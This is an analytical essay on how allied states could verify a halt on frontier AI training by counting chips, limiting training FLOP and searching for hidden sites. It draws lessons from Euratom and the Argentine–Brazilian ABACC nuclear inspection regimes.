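# Mutual inspection among allies as a way to police an AI halt coalition

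## What an AI halt coalition would have to check, and who could check it

An AI halt coalition is a group of states that agree not to train AI systems above a set limit and to check that every member complies. Training is the long computation that forms a model, whereas inference is running the finished model for users. Researchers who argue for a halt fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone can make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop the advance toward ASI, potentially for decades, and leave existing systems in use. They add that a halt would help against misuse, mass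 unemployment and geopolitical instability, so a government could want one without sharing their fear of extinction.

Each member of such an agreement gains if it alone keeps training, because it ends up with the strongest models. Leads in this field are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A state has no reason to cheat if it is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. But some governments will doubt the danger or trust their own engineers to manage it, and even a sincere member may start a secret programme because it suspects that a partner has one. Each member therefore needs evidence about what the others are doing, both to deter them from cheating and to reassure itself.

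A simple model shows how likely detection must be for the halt to hold. Suppose a member that trains in secret gains G if nobody notices and loses L if its partners find out, which happens with probability p. A member gains on average by cheating when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the halt holds only if p exceeds G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the partners must detect more than half of all secret programmes. If the punishment is so mild that L is only a quarter of G, they must detect more than four in five. Alliance plausibly lowers both G and L, because a state has less to gain from getting ahead of a friend than an enemy and may also expect a friend to forgive it.

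Scher and colleagues propose a much wider pact than one among allies. The United States and China would lead it, and it would have to include every country, because a halt observed only by cautious states would leave the rest free to continue AI development. They allow for stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A halt among allies could be one of those stages, or a core that others join later, though this is an inference from their proposal. A literature search in late 2026 found no published proposal detailing how allies would inspect one another for an AI halt. Any lesson from nuclear inspection or intelligence sharing is therefore also an inference, unless it is attributed to a named author.

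### Why proposals count chips and FLOP

Nobody can tell what a model will be able to do by inspecting the machines that are training it, and AI developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Proposals for a halt therefore limit compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI, because inspectors can count it. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training uses thousands of them at once. That many chips need a building and a large supply of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick.

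The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets two limits on this total. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from the coalition's authorities, who also monitor them, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A revision circulating in May 2026 also prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. In effect, a member would have to disclose every cluster above that size.

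These limits are strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. The MIRI group deliberately chose low figures, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low. It considers the numbers negotiable.

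The time a cluster needs to reach the two limits gives a rough idea of what inspectors would be looking for. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer achieves half that speed, clusters of different sizes reach the limits in the following times.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
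| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | half an hour | 2 days |

Lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve these times. Even so, a cluster of 16 chips would need years to break the ban, so a limit that low is reasonable and inspectors can ignore anything smaller. They would probably have to work fast, though, because a thousand hidden chips, a small number for a large technology company, could break the ban between monthly visits.

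FLOP has a serious weakness as a measure because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size could do the same work after three years. A single invention can bring a larger saving, such as the 7.2-fold reduction that one estimate they cite attributes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection used to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global body that applies them, has an easier task because it can work with fixed quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

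The MIRI draft would ban research that advances toward ASI or would undermine verification. Members would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But checking what researchers think about is very different from counting chips, and a coalition could count chips well and still fail to detect banned research.

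### Three questions about the chips

**Is every chip declared?** Inspectors would compare what manufacturers made and sold with what each member reports, then count the chips at each declared site, a facility that its owner has reported to the inspecting body. New chips are easier to trace because so few firms make them. Chips already in the world are harder to trace, but Scher and colleagues insist on finding those too, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's stock. A gap in the records would prove little by itself. Chips break, and owners scrap or resell them, so a thousand missing chips might be in a secret cluster or might only reflect bad record-keeping.

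Inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are doing, because a site can report every chip it holds and still use them to break the agreement. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, so a large data centre full of busy chips would be normal, and inspectors would have to tell inference from training. If they found training of a permitted size, they would also have to confirm that the developer used only approved methods. The technical means of checking range from records to devices attached to the hardware, and most of them bring an outsider close to a company's secrets.

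**Are there hidden sites?** Inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. The MIRI group would assign this search to intelligence and police agencies, which would combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, tips from insiders and challenge inspections (visits that one party can demand to a place it suspects). The group thinks large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but may appear as governments realize what ASI would mean for their power. This is the most awkward check for allies, because looking for a hidden site in a friendly country means spying on it or demanding entry on suspicion.

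These checks depend on one another. Perfect monitoring of a declared data centre achieves little if half of a member's chips never arrived there. A complete inventory also makes the search for hidden sites much easier, because it shows whether any chips are missing. A coalition could assign accountants to the inventory, engineers to monitor how the chips are used, and intelligence officers to search for hidden sites.

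### Who could inspect

States could use cross-inspection, in which each sends its own nationals to inspect the other's sites. Each government then learns what it needs from its own officials, whom it trusts. But a small member may not have enough specialists to send, and any visiting inspector could be a spy.

Alternatively, the agreement could create a body to carry out inspections. A common inspectorate is a permanent body of this kind that employs its own inspectors, who answer to the group and not to any single member. Peer inspection includes both inspection by other members and inspection by a body the members jointly run. The MIRI draft combines the two, with a technical body that coordinates verification while the United States and China also keep the means to verify for themselves.

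The members could instead give the task to an existing body. The IAEA has inspectors and decades of practice, but in nuclear inspection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on AI, and governments and companies plan to build on its work in a common framework for evaluating AI risks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). However, evaluating models doesn't provide practice in searching for undeclared chips.

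Three existing arrangements among friendly or reconciled states offer something to copy.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was founded by a 1957 treaty and covers the member states of the European Union. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material in all of those states, including France, which has nuclear weapons.

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) was founded in 1991, after the two countries had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes. It sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites.

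Five Eyes, which grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement, is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share much of what they collect through national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing), but they do not send inspectors.

Each arrangement suggests a way allies should police a halt: through a common inspectorate, through members inspecting each other, or through shared intelligence without inspectors. A fourth view is that a coalition should inspect its allies as strictly as it would inspect rivals. The MIRI draft is closest to this view, since it assumes throughout that the parties do not trust one another.

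### The political situation in December 2026

Governments and companies signed or announced many AI safety measures in the autumn of 2026. Judging by the published accounts, none of these limits how much compute anyone may use for training.

The main instrument in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, internal teams that verify the monitoring, third-party auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal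 team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Those auditors will check whether models behave as they should, whereas a halt inspector would need to check how many chips a company has and what it trains on them.

Washington and Beijing are talking about narrower measures than a halt. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release, and said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people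 should stay involved in major military decisions, but Bessent presented this as no restraint on the race for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while the Canadian prime minister warned that the lack of global governance is an "enormous risk" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

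Friendly states have come closest to acting as a group in the Paris Call, a declaration of 9 November sponsored by President Macron of France. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first states to sign. Britain, Japan and the United States, represented by Bessent, took part in the talks but are not on that list. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Call's principles.

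The signatories promise independent evaluations and better incident reporting, and the developers among them also promise mechanisms to shut their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA considers the text too weak. A more basic problem for a halt is that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a training limit that bound only the first six signatories would not cover most of the work. A United Nations summit in Barbados the same month produced a call for talks on a common risk framework, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

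Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to inspectors inside AI companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match this kind of access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements as useful work by credible partners but argued that they fall short of the pledge.

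These evaluators enter by invitation, and no state backs them if a company ends their access. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access to its information instead. An allied inspector checking a halt would want much the same records, and would report what they contain to a foreign government or to a body run by several governments.

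## The case for a common inspectorate: Euratom

Euratom is the best evidence that friendly states will let a joint body inspect their companies and, if necessary, overrule their governments. Its inspectors have been at work since 1960. Allies who copied it for an AI halt would have one permanent body check chips instead of inspecting each other directly.

The main advantage of a common inspectorate is that no member has to accuse an ally. If Canada sent its own officials into a French data centre, people in France would ask what Canada suspected. A common inspectorate visits every member as a matter of routine, so its visits don't imply suspicion. It is also simpler, because it needs only one staff and one set of rules, whereas ten members inspecting each other in pairs would need 45 bilateral relationships, and the 27 members of the EU would need 351. Small members would not need their own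 chip specialists. Because one body holds every member's accounts, it can also notice when a shipment leaves one country and never arrives in another. All of these points are inferences from nuclear practice.

### Why six states agreed to it in 1957

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty on 25 March 1957. They were short of energy and wanted to build a nuclear industry quickly. The United States, the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only for civilian use and only if it stayed traceable. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the founders introduced safeguards mainly to meet this condition. Safeguards were also meant to prevent West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

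Common inspection gave American suppliers one guarantee that covered every buyer. It also put West Germany under the same civil rules as France, which presumably made those rules easier to accept. The members tolerated inspectors because inspection gave them access to fuel.

### What the inspectors may do

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (European Union, 2016) set out Euratom's safeguards powers. These apply even before a plant opens, because Article 78 requires anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Operators also need the Commission's approval for the techniques they use to chemically process used fuel, a process that can separate out plutonium. The IAEA has no such power to authorise what operators do.

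Article 79 requires operators to keep records of their material and produce them for the Commission. Operators also tell their own government what they have sent the Commission, but the government has no right to intervene. Under the rules in force until 2025, operators declared all flows of material every month and took inventory once a year, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*.

Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places and data, and to all people who deal with the material, as far as their task requires. The Commission recruits the inspectors and must consult a state only once about each one, before that inspector's first assignment there. The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors, but those officials may not delay them. The treaty does not oblige the Commission to announce a visit.

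If someone refuses an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to compel it. If waiting three days would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. If a government fails to correct a breach by the Commission's deadline, the Commission can take that government to the Court without the preliminary exchange that EU law normally requires. The Commission can also impose sanctions on operators directly.

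Euratom's strangest rule is that the Community formally owns the fissile material its members produce or import (Article 86), although the holders have unlimited rights to use it (Article 87). This changes little from day to day. But the Court reasoned in 1978 that because the Community owns the material, any loss or misuse of it necessarily concerns the Community. A government therefore cannot dismiss missing plutonium as an internal matter.

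### How they check the accounts

Most of Euratom's inspection work is bookkeeping. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), written while Britain was still a member, describes the steps. Software checks each declaration for lateness and errors, then matches every declared shipment within the EU to a declared receipt. Inspectors compare the declarations with the operator's own records. Finally, they check the material itself with measuring equipment, cameras, samples and tamper-proof seals, using simpler methods at small sites.

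The arithmetic is the same as in any warehouse:

book inventory = last physical inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Cameras cover the time between visits, and inspectors in Luxembourg review the footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a new AI tool that cut the number of events they had to examine in a six-month period from 700 to 11. The Centre is part of the Commission and developed the tool itself.

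Inspectors plan most visits with the operator, partly because diverting material from many installations, such as power reactors, is technically hard. They carried out 82 unannounced or short-notice (48 hours or less) inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. Both were pandemic years, so these numbers may be unusually low.

Euratom has a serious limit as a model. Its inspections are designed to find errors in the accounts, differences between a plant and its declared design, and diversion of declared material. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which cites a 1997 source, inspectors do not routinely use methods meant to find undeclared activity, such as testing the environment for radioactivity. Since 2004 an additional protocol has given the IAEA wider powers to look for such activity in the EU, so European states do not depend on Euratom alone to find it.

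### What the members gave up

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes safeguards as an exclusive competence of the Community, with the Commission acting as regulator. In practice, each member gave up:

- the power to regulate safeguards on civil nuclear material in its own territory
- control over what its companies tell the inspectors
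- the choice of who inspects, and when
- the last word when a company or an official refuses an inspection
- the freedom to settle safeguards terms with foreign suppliers by itself
- any claim to own the fissile material

Member governments kept some control over Euratom's inspections. Military material is outside the system. The Council, where the member governments sit, must approve the reporting rules and can change the inspection procedures only by unanimous vote. The inspectors have no police, so they depend on national authorities to get them in if they are refused entry.

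A member can also leave. Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020 when it left the EU, although the old arrangements continued until the end of that year. Until then Euratom had kept the central accounts for Britain's civil nuclear sites, so Britain had to prepare a national system to replace it. That dependence makes leaving harder, which helps to keep members in a common inspectorate. But an inspectorate that belongs to a larger union can lose a member over a dispute unrelated to inspection.

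Fuel was the immediate reason the six member states accepted these losses, but the institutions around the treaty made the losses easier to accept. The six had already put coal and steel under a common authority, and they founded the European Economic Community on the same day as Euratom. One court served all of these communities, so a government that defied its rulings on uranium would also have weakened the court that protected its exporters.

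Mildenstein cites the same 1997 study for the claim that Euratom has greatly increased mutual confidence and that every member respects it. This is plausible, but she works for the institution that runs the system, and there is no comparable group of states without a common inspectorate. The members also had few reasons to cheat, since most relied on American protection. Euratom's record is good evidence that allies can accept a common inspectorate for decades, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an ally determined to deceive it.

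### Why the rules changed in 2025

A Commission evaluation in 2022 found that the 2005 reporting rules had worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology changed. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced them on 6 July 2025. The main changes lighten the duties of holders of small amounts of material and require builders of certain complex installations to plan for safeguards at the design stage, an approach called safeguards by design. They also introduce templates for unfamiliar types of site, such as deep waste repositories and novel reactors, and make more of the reporting electronic (European Commission, 2025).

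Safeguards by design would suit data centres well, because meters and cameras are much easier to install during construction than after the machines are running. Euratom's timetable for revising its rules would be too slow for AI. About three years passed between the evaluation and the new rules, and the next evaluation may come as late as 2035. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, which would make any fixed training limit meaningless. An AI inspectorate would need the power to lower its limits within months, so governments would have to give up a veto that Euratom's members kept.

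### What the same design would mean for chips

The treaty's main powers have fairly direct equivalents, although the right-hand column is an inference and not anyone's published plan.

| Euratom | An AI halt coalition |
|---|---|
| Operators declare the design of each plant | Companies declare the chips, network and power supply of each data centre |
| Operators report stocks and flows to the Commission | Chipmakers, cloud companies and data centres report every sale, transfer and disposal to a coalition body |
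| Inspectors have access to places, data and people | Inspectors enter server halls, read job records and question engineers |
| The President of the Court rules on a refusal within three days | A judge with authority across the coalition does the same |
| The Community owns the fissile material | The coalition owns the chips and the companies use them |

Euratom's accounting would transfer best. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors could avoid the measurement errors that come with powders and liquids. Euratom also has a precedent for counting unequal items in a common unit, since it converts uranium into "effective kilograms" by multiplying the weight by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram enriched to 90% counts as 0.81, and one enriched to 4% counts as 0.0016. H100-equivalents would be the common unit for chips of different speeds. Article 80 lets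 the Commission require operators to put surplus fissile material into supervised storage, and the coalition could apply the same rule to idle chips.

But inspectors would have to count much more often. Suppose a data centre held 50,000 H100s at the last count, then received 4,000, shipped 1,500 and scrapped 300. The book inventory is 52,200. If inspectors find 51,900, then 300 chips are missing, or 0.6% of the stock. At half their full speed, those 300 chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about eleven weeks, so an annual count might come long after the run had finished.

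A complete count of chips would still leave a large gap in verification, because a company can break the agreement without moving its chips. Diverting plutonium means moving it, which seals and cameras may reveal. But a company can switch its chips from serving customers to forbidden training by loading different software, and a camera would show no change. Euratom's methods would therefore help establish which chips exist and where they are, but inspectors would need other tools to find out what the chips are doing.

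Surprise visits at Euratom's pace could not fill this gap. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 23 days to reach the ban's threshold. If 62 surprise visits a year were spread over the EU's roughly 100 nuclear power plants alone, each plant would have about a 4% chance of a visit in any 23-day period. To deter a cheat that stands to gain as much as it could lose, the coalition needs a detection rate above 50%. With random visits alone, that would take about eleven per site per year, even if every visit during a forbidden run exposed it. Euratom does not have to rely on surprise visits alone, because it also has cameras, planned inspections and a material that is hard to steal. An AI inspectorate would probably have to rely on continuous monitoring inside data centres.

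The three-day court order has a similar problem. It is very fast for international law, but 10,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of computing in just over two days, and a company could delete its records much faster. An AI treaty would need an equivalent of Euratom's emergency order from the start, perhaps with a duty to stop the machines and preserve the records while the judge decides.

Common ownership of chips is the least promising part of the Euratom model. Companies buy chips with their own and their lenders' money, and neither would want a foreign body to own them. Euratom's founders adopted common ownership when there was little civil nuclear industry to object. A coalition could get most of the benefit from a licence that makes it illegal to sell, move or scrap large numbers of chips without telling the inspectorate.

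Hidden sites would remain the biggest weakness. A state that wants to cheat can do so wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors caught 90% of violations in declared data centres and 10% in secret ones, a careful government would build a secret one and face a 10% chance of being caught. A common inspectorate modelled on Euratom would therefore need help from intelligence agencies, or a right to search that goes beyond Euratom's routine practice.

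### What a coalition with the United States, Japan or South Korea would lack

The United States would have the most to lose from a common inspectorate and the least reason to accept one. In 1957 it supplied uranium from outside and could insist on inspection without being inspected. In an AI halt it would supply most of the advanced chips, through companies such as Nvidia, but most of the companies under inspection would also be American. Washington could make access to chips depend on inspection, as it did with uranium, and Japan and South Korea would have strong reasons to agree. It is much harder to see who could make the same demand of Washington. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, South Korea makes memory chips and Japan makes materials, but threatening to withhold them would damage the alliance the coalition depends on.

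West Germany's position in 1957 also has no close parallel in an AI coalition. West Germany was the member that worried the others, and it needed their trust. The member most able to race ahead on AI would be the United States, which needs its allies' approval far less. President Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI suggests that his administration would resist giving foreign inspectors a right of entry.

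No court has authority over these three countries as the Court of Justice does over EU members. The nearest equivalent was the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A coalition could instead require each member to pass a law obliging its own courts to rule on a refused inspection within a day or two. Members would give up much less sovereignty this way, but the decision would rest with judges in the country under suspicion, whose government might tell them that national security forbids the visit.

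Japan and South Korea would probably find inspection easier to accept than the United States would. As states without nuclear weapons, both must already admit IAEA inspectors to their civil nuclear sites, whereas the United States accepts such inspections voluntarily and chooses which activities to open. But Euratom's inspectors joined institutions that governments already obeyed for other reasons. Japan and South Korea share no authority that makes binding rules, either with each other or with the United States, so an AI inspectorate would have to be the first.

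A halt would also offer governments a worse bargain than Euratom did. The 1957 treaty was meant to speed up the growth of a new industry, and governments that accepted inspectors got more reactors, whereas accepting AI inspectors would mean getting fewer new models. The coalition could narrow this difference by guaranteeing its members chips for permitted uses, such as running existing models, and by cutting off anyone who refuses inspection. This would give every member except the one that controls the chip supply some of the incentive that Euratom's members had to accept inspectors.

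The EU states could build a full common inspectorate among themselves, since they already have the court and the Commission, and then join a wider coalition as a single bloc. Euratom similarly has nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Japan and seven other countries, which help assure suppliers that their material stays in peaceful use. But those agreements do not let Euratom inspect American or Japanese plants, and under an AI version on the same terms, only American inspectors would inspect American data centres.

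## The case for members inspecting each other: ABACC in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil send inspectors into each other's nuclear sites without a common court, common ownership of the material or any body that can overrule their governments. If the United States and its allies copied them, they could inspect each other's data centres while companies operating those in the United States stayed under American law alone. Washington would find this arrangement much easier to accept than anything resembling Euratom.

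Cross-inspection also gives inspectors a reason to look hard. A Brazilian engineer checking an Argentine enrichment plant comes from the country that would have the most to fear if Argentina cheated. ABACC cites impartiality as its reason for having each country's inspectors check the other's facilities.

The arrangement is also cheap. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) puts the agency's budget at about $5 million a year, split equally between the two countries. That is roughly $65,000 per site. ABACC saves money by borrowing working engineers for short missions instead of employing inspectors. Borrowing might suit AI even better, though this is an inference. Knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly, and few governments could afford to hire full-time the people who run data centres for most of the year, who would spot tricks that a career inspector might miss.

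### From secret programmes to inspections

In the late 1970s, military governments ran both Argentina and Brazil. The two countries had quarrelled for years over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná river, and both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they considered discriminatory because it let five powers keep their nuclear weapons.

Both countries were also learning to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Brazil had ordered a complete nuclear industry from West Germany in 1975, under strict safeguards, but the deal fell apart under American pressure. The Brazilian army, navy and air force then each started a secret programme outside those safeguards. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) reports that the navy's centrifuges reached 20% enrichment, while the army planned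 a reactor that could have made plutonium. In November 1984, a secret document from Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives among the programme's aims, supposedly for peaceful uses. The general who signed it later gave opening a channel as an example of such a use. Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche, and worked on extracting plutonium from used fuel.

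The military governments of Argentina and Brazil began the cooperation. They settled the dam dispute in 1979, and in May 1980 João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades. The two governments signed an agreement that year to work together on nuclear energy and exchange information, but neither gave up the option of building a nuclear weapon. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, argues that they cooperated because both resented US pressure on suppliers to withhold nuclear technology from them, and they expected to resist it better together.

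The two governments then exchanged small courtesies. In 1983, Argentina told Brazil that it had succeeded in enriching uranium before it told the public. Brazil did the same in 1987, when President José Sarney wrote personally to Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín.

By then both countries had civilian presidents, who issued five joint declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1988. The first, signed at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, committed them to purely peaceful use. In the text circulated by the United Nations, the presidents also said they hoped cooperation would help them cope with growing problems in the international supply of nuclear equipment. They set up a joint working group of scientists and diplomats, which became a permanent committee in 1988. Sara Kutchesfahani, who studied the committee's work for her doctorate, writes in Nuclear Engineering International that its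 members met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, and designed the system of mutual inspection that the presidents later adopted.

In July 1987 Sarney visited the Pilcaniyeu plant, which Argentina had never opened to the public. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in São Paulo state. These visits verified very little, because the presidents could not check inventories on a tour. But they showed that civilians now controlled both programmes, and they made it harder for either military to object when engineers asked to see the same buildings.

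The next two presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, formalized these gestures. Their declaration of November 1990 created common accounts for nuclear material and, according to a list of agreements in Nuclear Engineering International, began reciprocal inspections. On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and founded ABACC. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions. The agreement took effect that December, after both congresses had ratified it. A separate four-party agreement brought in the IAEA.

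### How an inspection runs

ABACC's inspectors are engineers and technicians who keep their regular jobs in the nuclear sector and work for the agency only during missions. Their national nuclear authorities recommend them, and ABACC trains them. *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and other agency staff, describes how a mission starts at headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Staff there brief the inspectors on the state of the plant and any unresolved discrepancies from earlier visits. Together they decide what to measure and which items to sample, and the inspectors pick up seals, flasks, instruments and the plant's accounts.

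The inspectors then go to the other country, where the plant's operator always accompanies them. They check the plant's accounts and material in much the same way as Euratom's inspectors. On some missions they also take swipe samples, which pick up tiny particles from surfaces and can reveal whether a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. This gives ABACC some protection against undeclared work at declared sites. Since ABACC has no laboratories of its own, it may send Brazilian samples to Argentina for analysis, and Argentine samples to Brazil.

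Back at headquarters, the inspectors write a report evaluating the plant's accounts and the adequacy of their own checks. Marzo and colleagues explain that these reports must be very detailed because the inspectors soon return to their other jobs. ABACC's permanent staff then review the report and tell the inspected country's authority their conclusions. They follow up any discrepancy, faster if it involves dangerous material. An unresolved discrepancy may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat must report to ABACC's governing Commission.

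In 2025, ABACC had 75 facilities under safeguards and carried out 119 inspections, about 1.6 per facility, using 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras. The 114 inspections in 2020 took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and reporting, or roughly eight per inspection. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports 874 inspector-days for 2023 and about 50 inspectors from each country, or around nine days a year per inspector.

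Inspectors can easily fit nine days a year around another job, but an AI coalition would probably need much more of their time. Keeping two inspectors at each of 75 data centres every day would take almost 55,000 inspector-days a year, about 60 times ABACC's total for 2020. Part-time inspection would work only if devices did most of the daily monitoring and inspectors visited mainly to check the devices and count the chips.

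### What each country keeps

Argentina and Brazil both kept their own nuclear regulators. ABACC checks nuclear activities in the two countries, but it does not license plants or govern operators. Gonzalez and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a "binational safeguards authority". In 2014 interviews with Dunlap, ABACC's planning directors made a similar point, contrasting it with Euratom, which does not answer to national nuclear authorities.

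Each country also keeps its own inspectors, who return home with what they have learned. To find out how Brazil runs its enrichment plants, an Argentine regulator could ask an Argentine who had been inside one. If a coalition employed all its inspectors itself, its members would get less of this direct knowledge.

Both countries kept a say in the findings. An Argentine and a Brazilian head the secretariat, and pairs of officials, one from each country, share the main technical jobs. Each country sends one diplomat and one nuclear official to the four-member Commission, so neither can outvote the other. When an anomaly arises, the Commission informs the country concerned. If a country has broken the agreement, the Commission informs both governments, and the offender must then remedy the breach.

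The weakness of this arrangement is that a country under suspicion fills half the seats of the body that considers its case. If the Commission split evenly over whether missing uranium was an innocent error, no neutral member could break the tie. Euratom's inspectors can take a government to court in the same situation.

Even in a deadlock, however, officials of both countries would already know about the missing uranium, and the other government could respond without waiting for a verdict. In the simple model of cheating, cross-inspection raises the probability that partners find out (p), but the cheat's losses (L) depend on how those partners decide to respond. This arrangement may be as much as the United States would accept, but it would work badly if coalition members preferred to ignore each other's violations.

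ABACC's rules are also easier to change than Euratom's. The basic principles are in an annex to the 1991 agreement, so the two countries would have to amend the agreement to change them. The detailed procedures are in a separate document that the Commission can update. An AI coalition could likewise put the promise to halt in its treaty and the chip counts and FLOP limits in a separate document. A commission of four officials could then tighten the limits as algorithms improved, if they agreed.

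### Whether trust came first

ABACC's directors think trust had to come first. Sonia Fernández Moreno, the Argentine director of planning, told Dunlap that confidence grew between engineers and technicians and later spread to politicians. She and her Brazilian colleague, Orpet Peixoto, said ABACC needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. If they are right, ABACC is a poor model for countries that distrust each other, but allies could copy it fairly easily.

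Others see a more hopeful precedent for rivals. They believe Argentina and Brazil were heading for an arms race, and that opening their nuclear programmes to each other helped to stop it. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, whose work Spektor summarises, argue that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. The archives contain some evidence of fear. A secret Brazilian study warned in 1981 that Argentina could build a nuclear device sooner than Brazil, but a year later Brazilian intelligence officers in Buenos Aires concluded that Argentina was not building one.

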